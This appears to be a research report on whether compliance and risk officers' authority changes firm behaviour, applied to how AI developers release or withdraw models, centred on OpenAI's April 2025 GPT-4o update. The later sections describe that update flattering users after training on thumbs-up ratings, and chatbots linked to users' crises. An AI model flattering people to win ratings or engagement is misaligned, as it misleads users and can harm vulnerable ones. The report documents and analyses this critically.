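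Compliance staff tend to prefer independence. Gaskin (2025), in *Half of Compliance Officers Have Anxiety*, described a survey of more than 300 of them by the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. Those who reported to legal were more than twice as likely as those with other common arrangements to call their reporting line ineffective. One respondent said that "Legal wins by default" in a dispute.

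That result is weaker than it sounds. According to Burke, 27 percent of compliance officers who report to legal called the arrangement ineffective, so most did not. The survey also measured opinions and stress, which may not reflect how many violations a firm has.

Peter Driscoll, who led the US Securities and Exchange Commission's inspections office, said in 2020 that there was "no easy answer" to the question of whom a CCO should report to. He thought it depended on the firm's size, leadership and culture, and on the CCO's experience, but he wanted the CCO to have at least a direct line to senior management. The Sentencing Guidelines allow a compromise in which the general counsel supervises the CCO day to day but cannot stop her from going to the board.

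The legal scholar Sean Griffith argues that government should not dictate how firms design compliance. One reason to agree is that a regulator doesn't pay for the structure it prescribes and usually knows less about the business than its managers do. Facebook is a difficult case for this view. The 2012 order already required the company to maintain a reasonable privacy program, though without the board-level controls that came later, and the FTC alleged that it failed to do so. Griffith's position is easier to defend for a firm that hasn't broken an earlier promise, especially while it is uncertain whether giving compliance officers more authority changes what firms do.

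### A compliance officer who didn't use his power

Thomas Haider, the chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, had the authority to cut off outlets that he suspected of fraud. He was the most senior employee directly overseeing both the fraud and anti-money-laundering departments. According to *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the fraud department proposed a policy in 2006 and 2007 for disciplining or terminating high-risk outlets. Haider had a draft by March 2007, but the sales department objected and MoneyGram did not adopt the policy while he worked there.

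In April 2007 the fraud department recommended closing specific outlets in Canada. It gave Haider and other managers spreadsheets on 49 of them, which together accounted for about 58 percent of reported fraud on transfers to Canada over six months. James Ugoh owned or ran four of the outlets, which had drawn 150 fraud reports, or roughly one per outlet every five days. Customers had lost more than $300,000. Ugoh later pleaded guilty to fraud-related crimes and admitted that almost all the money his outlets received came from fraud.

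Haider had the information and the power to act, but he left the vast majority of the 49 outlets open "in the face of pushback from the Sales Department". He had also set up the program so that the analysts who reported suspicious activity to the government generally did not receive the fraud department's figures on each outlet, which they needed to do their jobs.

The Treasury Department's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider in December 2014, according to Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office*. His lawyers argued that the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, did not make individuals responsible for a company's failures. Thomson Reuters' *MoneyGram CCO temporary employment bar* reported that the judge pointed to wording in the Act that allows penalties against individuals.

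Haider settled in May 2017. He admitted the conduct, paid $250,000 and accepted a three-year ban on compliance work for any money transmitter. His case was apparently the first in which FinCEN sought to penalize an individual for mismanaging an anti-money-laundering program, according to Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017).

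Personal liability gives a CCO a reason to resist the sales department, but the threat was distant in Haider's case, since he settled ten years after he received the spreadsheets. Liability can also discourage CCOs from accepting authority, because an officer who could have stopped a violation is easier to blame than one who could only advise against it. One respondent in Gaskin's survey feared that after an error of judgment "the feds are going to hold you individually accountable". A firm that wants its CCO to use a veto would have to support her against the sales department. MoneyGram's other senior managers had seen the same spreadsheets but apparently did not give Haider that support.

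The Haider case was brought under a law about money laundering. In other settings, a CCO's legal risk depends on the rules that apply to the firm. Meta's privacy compliance officers risk penalties if they sign a false certification. A CCO at an ordinary Delaware company breaches the oversight duty only by acting in bad faith, so a CCO who argues against a harmful chatbot and is overruled would probably not be liable for breaching that duty.

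<!-- Note for the editor: The Compliance Week percentages in the brief are left out because the readable part of the page does not give them. Griffith's paper could not be opened, so the section gives only the thesis stated in the brief, and the reasons for and against it are the report's own. His argument should be checked against the paper before publication. -->

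## Whether more authority for compliance and risk officers changes what firms do

MoneyGram's chief compliance officer had the power to close suspicious outlets but left most of them open. One case can't show how often that happens, and surveys of compliance officers record only opinions, so researchers have compared many firms. None of their studies concerns AI models. Most concern banks, and most of the bank studies look at the chief risk officer (CRO), the executive responsible for spotting large potential losses anywhere in the firm.

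### Measuring a risk officer's standing

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 US bank holding companies that together held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used public filings to collect six facts about each company for every year from 1994 to 2009.

| Item | What counts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Risk officer | The bank has an officer responsible for risk across the whole firm | 80.6% of cases |
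| Rank | That person is an executive officer | 40.2% of cases |
| Top pay | That person is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% of cases |
| Relative pay | The officer's pay without shares and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| Committee experience | At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% of cases |
| Committee activity | The committee met more often than the average one | 43.9% of cases |

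They combined the six items into one index with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the banks differ. If rank, pay and frequent committee meetings tend to go together, they get large weights. The researchers therefore don't have to decide which item matters most, but an item that protects banks well could still get a small weight if it doesn't vary with the others.

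The pay figures are partly guesses, because companies have to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives. If a risk officer was outside the top five, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed they earned just less than the fifth. If a bank had no risk officer, they used the chief financial officer's pay when it was available, so the bank could still score on this item. They report that their results became stronger when they gave such banks a zero instead.

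The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was 13.2 percent lower, or about 4.1 percent instead of 4.7. A comparison between different banks gave a smaller reduction of 5.4 percent. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis also had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008.

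Stronger controls went with higher profits. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index went with a return on assets about 0.17 percentage points higher, against an average of 1.07 percent. Good risk officers may prevent costly mistakes, or profitable banks may be able to afford better risk officers. Stronger controls went with higher share returns only in the crisis years, so a chief executive who strengthened the risk officer's position in ordinary times would not have been rewarded with higher share returns.

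### Why the index may not be the cause

A cautious bank may both avoid risky loans and pay its risk officer well, without the officer changing any decisions. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation in how banks behaved after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The banks with the highest tail risk that year had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk persists even after a bad year.

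The 13.2 percent figure comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, which accounts for lasting attitudes toward risk but not for changes in attitude. A new chief executive who dislikes risk might sell the riskiest assets and promote the risk officer in the same year, and the index would then appear to have reduced the risk.

To deal with that, they looked at how much other banks of similar size had raised their indexes between 1998 and 2000. They used this figure to predict each bank's own index in later years, and found that higher predicted indexes went with lower risk. They reasoned that a rival's decision to promote its risk officer shouldn't affect a bank's losses except by encouraging the bank to do the same. But banks of similar size also share regulators and markets, so whatever led the rivals to strengthen their controls may have reduced the bank's risk in other ways.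 Ellul and Yerramilli accept that changing attitudes matter in practice and are very hard to separate from the effect of the controls. They argue only that such changes can't explain the whole result.

The study also does not clearly show what strong risk officers did differently, including whether they kept their banks away from the mortgage securities that set off the crisis. Banks with a higher index at first appeared to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very large holdings of the biggest banks.

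### Banks that had to appoint someone

A law that forces banks to appoint a risk officer gets around part of this problem, because a bank must then have one regardless of its own attitude. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules made under it required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and that committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses these requirements as a natural experiment on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It measures risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

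Their first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at banks that had to act with the change at banks that already complied. Suppose daily price swings fall from 2.5 to 1.7 percent in the first group after the law and from 2.6 to 1.8 percent in the second. The swings fall by 0.8 points in both groups, so the estimated effect of the new committees is zero. If we looked only at the first group, we would credit the committees with the whole fall. The method assumes that risk would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law.

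In the real data, risk fell sharply in both groups after the law passed. It fell no more at the 14 banks that had to create a committee than at the 38 that already had one. It fell less at the four banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer than at the 19 that already had one, and the difference equaled 23 percent of the typical bank's risk.

That last result probably doesn't mean that risk officers make banks riskier. Risk had risen more during the financial crisis at banks that already had a CRO, so it had further to fall afterward, which made the four banks that added one look worse by comparison. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant. An average over four banks also depends heavily on what else happened at each.

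Their second method, regression discontinuity, uses the fact that a bank with $10.1 billion in assets had to have a committee, while a very similar bank with $9.9 billion did not. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at $10 billion. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant drop. To get enough banks, they had to include any with between $3 billion and $17 billion, and banks at the two ends of that range may have little in common. They couldn't use this method for CROs because only three suitable banks had assets near $50 billion.

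The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), also finds no evidence of a causal effect. With so few banks, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result also applies only to banks that acted only when the law required it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues say they can't tell whether a bank that voluntarily sets up a risk committee becomes safer.

### Presence and authority

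The two studies can both be right, because they measured different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues recorded whether a bank had an executive with "risk" in the title, so a bank that gave that title to a middle manager counted the same as one that gave it to its third-highest-paid executive. Ellul and Yerramilli's index would score the second bank much higher. Ellul and Yerramilli also defined a risk officer more loosely, including a chief credit officer or compliance officer responsible for the whole firm. By 2008 every bank in their sample had one, so from then on index scores could differ only because of rank, pay and the committee.

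On this reading, appointing an officer reduces risk only if the officer has authority. Some other research suggests the same. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Keys and colleagues, which found that mortgages from lenders with relatively well-paid risk managers defaulted less often. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a study by Vincent Aebi and two co-authors, which found that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 if the CRO reported to the board, but that having a risk committee made no difference.

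The link between the index and lower risk is weaker evidence for authority than it seems, because Ellul and Yerramilli couldn't trace it to the risk officer's power. When they replaced the index with two separate measures, the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's committee, neither was significantly linked to tail risk in comparisons of the same bank over time.

Another possibility is that the chief executive's willingness to listen matters more than the risk officer's presence or authority. A chief executive who wants to hear bad news gives the risk officer a high rank, while one who doesn't will meet a legal requirement by appointing someone unlikely to challenge them. This would explain the results of both studies, and it would mean that a law requiring high rank and pay as well as a title might still achieve little. No study here tests such a law, because Dodd-Frank did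 not specify how much banks had to pay their risk officers.

### Risk officers and derivatives

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that chief risk officers (CROs) made banks take more risk. They examined the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset), namely credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and simpler. The assets underlying JPMorgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when the bank promoted a CRO, and 2008.

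They offer two explanations. One is that few bank leaders wanted to hear about disasters during the boom of the 1990s, so risk managers began to promise higher returns for each unit of risk, and derivatives looked like a good way to deliver them. The other is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something virtuous to feel free to misbehave. Once a bank had a senior risk officer, other managers may have felt less need to watch their own risks.

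The cause could also run the other way, since a bank that plans to expand in complex derivatives has good reason to hire a CRO first. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations had a higher index the following year, as one would expect if the trading came first. The contrast between complex and simple derivatives fits both this explanation and the one that risk managers favored sophisticated products, because a bank needs a specialist more for credit derivatives than for futures. It fits moral licensing less well, because managers who had stopped worrying about risk would presumably have been careless about more kinds of contract.

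Pernell argues that new federal laws in the early 2000s led banks to promote their risk experts to show that they complied. If outside pressure prompted the appointments, the banks' own plans for derivatives are less likely to have caused them. But banks could still choose how to respond, and those that expected to take more risk may have responded first. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that derivatives holdings rose somewhat at the four banks that Dodd-Frank compelled to appoint a chief risk officer, compared with the other banks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

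More derivatives trading doesn't necessarily mean a riskier bank, either. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more derivatives had slightly lower tail risk, though the difference was too small to matter. Pernell also raises the puzzle of Canada, where many banks appointed CROs before the crisis without getting into nearly the same trouble. She suggests that Canadian CROs may have had different goals, or that chief executives and large investors controlled them better. The first explanation is more useful for other industries because it implies that a firm should check what its risk officer is trying to maximize before giving that person more power.

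### Senior compliance officers and bribery

Less of this research covers chief compliance officers (CCOs) than risk officers. Liu, Xu and Liu (2021), in *To control or to compromise?*, found that firms with a higher-ranking CCO were more likely to have violated the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. They conclude that promoting the CCO can allow more aggressive policies, and call the promotion a "compromise" instead of a "control".

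Reverse causation is a serious problem for this conclusion. Firms in riskier businesses, such as an oil company working in countries where officials expect bribes, need a senior CCO more than other firms do. A firm under investigation also has a reason to promote its CCO, because prosecutors consider the position's seniority when deciding how harshly to treat the firm. Liu and colleagues found that auditors charged more to firms with a prominent CCO even when there was no violation, and took this as a sign that auditors see a risk in the promotion. But the auditors may have been charging for risks that had already led the firm to promote its CCO.

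A good chief compliance officer (CCO) can also make a firm look worse. Suppose employees at each of two firms pay ten bribes. The first firm's powerful CCO finds four and reports them to the government. The second firm's weak CCO finds none, and a journalist uncovers one. The public record then shows four times as many bribes at the first firm, even though both had the same number.

To support their explanation, Liu and colleagues would need to show that violations became more common after promotions, and that the firms' expectation of trouble had not prompted the promotions. The link they found gives good reason to doubt that seniority alone prevents bribery, but it does not show that seniority encourages it.

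### Approval of individual decisions

The evidence is better when an officer has to approve a specific act before it happens. US law forbids executives and directors from trading their own company's shares on important information that the public doesn't have. Many companies therefore bar insiders from trading around events such as earnings announcements, and many also require the general counsel to approve each insider's trades in advance.

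Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011), in *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, compared insiders' trades at companies with different policies. A 2008 draft used the policies of 260 US companies, according to the Law Department Management Blog. About 80 percent of the companies in the later version required approval for insiders' trades. The trades earned 0.03 percent a day more than their risk justified at companies that did not require approval, and lost 0.01 percent a day at companies that did. Over 180 days, the gap comes to 7.2 percent.

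Rules that barred insiders from trading during closed windows seem to have worked only when the general counsel also had to approve trades. About 24 percent of all insider trades took place in closed windows, and these trades earned 0.06 percent a day, more than trades at other times. When the general counsel had to approve them, trades in closed windows lost 0.01 percent a day.

Jagolinzer and colleagues found that the approval requirement was more common where insiders knew much more than the public, so a lack of inside information is unlikely to explain the smaller profits at companies that had it. The gap in profits also remained when they matched companies on how much insiders could gain from what they knew. In earlier periods, insiders at the companies that required approval had not made smaller profits than others. This is strong evidence that the requirement reduced insiders' profits,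 though a company that introduced it may have become stricter with its executives in other ways at the same time.

Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, found an even clearer effect in 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. Banks typically give loan officers a reason to lend as much as possible and risk managers a reason to worry about losses, as an earlier draft of the paper explained. At this bank, a risk manager had to approve a loan if the applicant's data put it on the risky side of a cutoff. Loans just on the safe side needed no such approval, although they were almost as risky. The bank also moved the cutoff during the period, so Berg could compare similar loans before and after the change. The risk managers' involvement cut the default rate by more than half.

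In a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, the church official who argued against making someone a saint. The official knew no more than anyone else but had different incentives. He rarely defeated a candidate, because people knew he would examine their case and took that into account. If risk managers work the same way, the number of loans they reject is a poor measure of their influence, since a reviewer who blocks one proposal in a hundred may be useless or may have led everyone to submit better proposals.

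Loan officers may be able to avoid reviews of this kind by manipulating the score that triggers them. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) examined almost 250,000 loan applications and found that officers paid by volume significantly manipulated borrowers' ratings, even when a formula calculated those ratings from hard data alone. An officer could, for instance, enter a higher income for the applicant so that the risk manager never sees the loan.

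### When the violation pays the firm

A risk manager who turns down a bad loan protects the bank's profits, because the bank loses money when a borrower defaults. A general counsel who blocks an insider's trade denies one executive a private gain at no cost to the company. In contrast, an officer dealing with a harmful but profitable model has to stop something that makes money for the firm.

Research on corporate monitors comes closer to the case of a harmful but profitable model, because many corporate crimes are profitable for the company. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* covers firms that had reached deferred or nonprosecution agreements, in which prosecutors agree not to pursue charges if the firm meets certain conditions. Firms whose agreements included a monitor had 18 to 25 percent fewer violations while the monitor was on site, but the improvement did not last after the monitor left.

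Firms with monitors are hard to compare fairly with other firms because they tend to have committed the worst offenses. They may have had more room to improve, and prosecutors were also watching them closely. If the effect is real, its disappearance suggests that the firms behaved better only while someone was watching. A monitor has outside backing because the firm accepted the monitor to avoid prosecution. A CCO whom the chief executive can dismiss has less backing, so 18 to 25 percent may overstate what an internal officer could achieve against a profitable violation.

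### Applying this to models

An AI firm that appoints a head of safety or a committee without changing who decides is much like the banks that Dodd-Frank forced to make similar appointments, and its behavior will probably change little. The appointment may do some harm if product managers conclude that someone else is now looking after safety. This effect, called moral licensing, is the less convincing of the two explanations for what happened at the banks, so the harm is only a possibility.

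Requiring an officer's approval for each launch has better support. Like a mortgage, a launch can't go ahead until someone approves it, and the reviewer can examine it first. To also cover models already in use, a firm could make approvals expire, for example after six months, so that the product team has to reapply with the complaint figures.

The team that wants to launch a model should not produce the score that determines whether the model gets reviewed. Suppose a firm's safety staff review a chatbot only if it gives false answers in more than 2 percent of test conversations. If the product team chooses those conversations, it can pick easy ones to keep the rate below 2 percent, much as a loan officer can adjust a rating.

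Mortgage defaults are also easy to count, and within a few years the bank can see which loans went bad and whether its risk managers were right. A chatbot that gradually makes some users more isolated produces no such record, so the firm may never learn whether an officer was right to block it.

A large firm that changes its advertising or recommendation models hundreds of times a year could measure what its own reviewers achieve. It could set a fixed threshold for review, as Berg's bank did, and compare user complaints about changes just above and just below it. It would need to count harm to users as well as its own losses, because a change that earns money by misleading people would look like a success in the firm's accounts.

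## How AI developers decide to release, hold or withdraw a model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT although some of the staff who tried out each new model before launch thought it was off. The update flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. A week after the launch, OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe what staff saw in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

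### How the flattering update got out

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trained each update to score well on several reward signals, which measured qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

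Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for 10 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

Engineers built many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. That mattered to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. In early 2023, OpenAI had begun tracking how often people used the chatbot, and by April 2025 the rate at which users returned was an important measure of success.

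HH also had to go through a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise.

OpenAI and three of its employees disagree about how clear this warning was. The company wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them to please them), and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the formal test results did not include that discussion.

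OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a launch. The safety tests that could were mostly about malicious users. The company also tested for made-up facts and deception, but mainly to track its overall progress. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Yet OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

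The company then had to weigh good test results against the testers' unease. It launched HH "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". Neither account names the person who made the final decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions so that it would flatter users less, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

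### Why a measured gain beats an unmeasured worry

A product team can use an A/B test to estimate what it will gain, but an uneasy tester has no figure for what the firm or its users might lose. Decision-makers tend to count an unquantified harm as zero when they compare it with the gain, even if none of them believes it is zero.

Rare harms are also harder to detect than popularity. In a sample of conversations from after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, which doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused them. Suppose that an update doubles this rate and also raises the share of users who return the next day from 50 to 52 percent. A firm gives the old version to 10,000 people and the new one to another 10,000, with these results:

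| Outcome | Old version | New version | Difference | Typical chance variation in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the next day | 5,000 | 5,200 | 200 | 71 |
| Show signs of psychosis or mania | 7 | 14 | 7 | 4.6 |

The rise in returning users is almost three times the typical chance variation, so the product team can be confident that it is real. The rise in cases of distress is only one and a half times the typical chance variation, so it could be due to chance. But if such cases did double, another 560,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time would be affected.

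A test with 100,000 people on each version would show the doubling clearly, with 140 cases against 70, but only if someone counted the cases. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

The worry about the update's tone was even easier to overrule because the update combined several improvements, and holding it back would have delayed all of them.

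There is a reasonable case for trusting the numbers, because testers' hunches are sometimes wrong and a company that let every hunch stop a launch would release very little. But the company could have delayed the update without canceling it. Suppose a week of extra testing would cost $10 million in lost revenue and show whether the testers are right, and launching a bad update would cost the company and its users $100 million. The delay is then worthwhile if the testers are right more than 10 percent of the time. To find out, a company has to record its testers' doubts and check later how many were justified.

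### What OpenAI changed and what it kept

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations.

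These promises address the mistake directly, because they let a tester's judgment count against a good score. But OpenAI didn't say who would weigh the testers' judgment against the scores, or whether testers could hold back a launch themselves.

The rollback also removed less of the flattery than it seemed to. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

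Withdrawing HH was an easy commercial decision because users were ridiculing it and keeping it would have hurt the business. GG was a harder case because it flattered users without provoking a backlash, and OpenAI kept it. In August, the company replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Cases like these can't establish how much the chatbot contributed, but HH can't explain most of them because it was available for only a few days.

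Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said OpenAI looks at whether users return because it shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

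A growth target doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened its safeguards. The same month, Stanford psychiatrists working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. But product staff had a target to meet, and the April update had shown that flattery could help them meet it.

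### Grok and Character.AI under legal pressure

Angry users were enough to make OpenAI withdraw HH. xAI and Character.AI also faced threats from regulators and courts when they changed their products, and the two companies gave up very different things.

xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026, after the backlash over sexualized pictures, but only on its social network, X. Free users could still reach them through the separate Grok app. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 14 California's attorney general announced an investigation too. X then said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people there to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

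xAI is not known to have explained who made either decision. Elon Musk, who controlled the company, could have overruled anyone involved.

The revenue at stake came from subscriptions, and X's first measure could increase it by limiting the tools to subscribers. If 1,000 people were using the tools for abuse and 50 of them subscribed at $8 a month to continue, the number of abusers would fall by 95 percent, but the company would earn $400 a month from those who remained. Meta's surcharge on suspected scammers had a similar weakness. X argued that the limit made it easier to hold abusers accountable, which is plausible because subscribers have to give payment details. Only the later ban required the company to turn down money from people who wanted abusive pictures.

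The ban did not end xAI's legal exposure. The European Commission opened an investigation later in January, and Virginia's lawsuit followed in November.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI, which lets people chat with fictional characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat, its main product, for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. They could still use other features, such as creating stories and videos.

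The company said that minors made up less than 10 percent of its users. If they paid as often as adults, less than a tenth of its subscription revenue was at risk. The legal threat was large in comparison. A mother had sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and other families had since sued too. The FTC had demanded information from the company in September 2025, and the day before the announcement, US senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors.

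Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families. Kentucky sued it that same month, even though the company had already ended chats for teenagers. There is no evidence that losing teenage users caused the company's later bankruptcy.

Legal pressure came before both companies' decisions, but the timing doesn't show how much that pressure mattered. Neither company is known to have acted because an internal safety officer insisted. Character.AI's decision is the stronger example of a firm giving up revenue, because no court or regulator had ordered it to end the chats.

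### Who can stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, divides the decision among three groups. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, which consists of board members, oversees leadership's decision.

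OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the safety committee's power to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. OpenAI strengthened the committee's position in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its new for-profit structure. It committed to keeping the committee under its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and to letting the committee halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. The for-profit company's directors must also set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions.

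On paper, the OpenAI committee's power to stop a launch is much stronger than the powers most chief compliance officers have. The committee doesn't work for the chief executive, and a public official can hold OpenAI to its commitments. But the committee depends heavily on management for information, and a launch that leadership has approved goes ahead unless the committee steps in. The committee is not publicly known to have halted a launch over leadership's objections.

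In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on controlling AI, joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment put an open critic in a position to influence releases. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian-language article *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, cited a TechCrunch report that described the committee as having the final say over new models. The report added that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent security incidents.

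Critics object to leadership's position between the two safety groups. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recommended in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. One argument for keeping the override is that someone has to weigh the group's advice against other considerations and answer for the result, but OpenAI's leaders also answer for growth. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so a competitor's decision could change what leadership is willing to approve.

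Anthropic's chief executive has a similar role. Under the 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety executive decided together whether a model had adequate safeguards. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision before going ahead. The trust elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and sold shares to the public. Public shareholders may add to the pressure for revenue, though the trust exists partly to counter such pressure.

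### Reviews between training and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a more detailed process. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model now goes through three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

OpenAI now reviews a model before employees use it, a step missing from its older process. A model in everyday use inside OpenAI can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so it can do damage long before any customer sees it. The Future of Life Institute had asked OpenAI in July to assess such risks before broad internal use instead of afterward.

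OpenAI is also working toward safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. A safety case requires the people who want to proceed to show that the model is safe, which reverses the burden that the Model Behavior team faced in April 2025. But a safety case is only as good as its evidence, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

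Outside researchers are starting to check some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models' alignment (how reliably they behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

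### Powers designed for catastrophes

Most of these powers exist to prevent disasters such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the catastrophic and systemic risks defined in California and EU law. Other developers' policies have a similar scope. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the policies of 12 companies and describes them as plans for managing catastrophic risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the companies' policies as ways of managing severe risks.

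A chatbot that flatters people into staying longer would not cross a threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither would an advertising model that serves scams or an image tool that makes fake nude pictures of people. A release process can therefore be strict about a model's ability to break into computers and still leave decisions about a harmful personality to the product team.

OpenAI's process also covers harms short of catastrophe, though. Its 2025 promise to block launches over behavior applies to flattery, and its agreement with California mentions risks to teenagers. The company now searches conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm. But its promise on behavior is self-imposed and was made in a blog post, while a board committee and state law back its commitments on severe risks.

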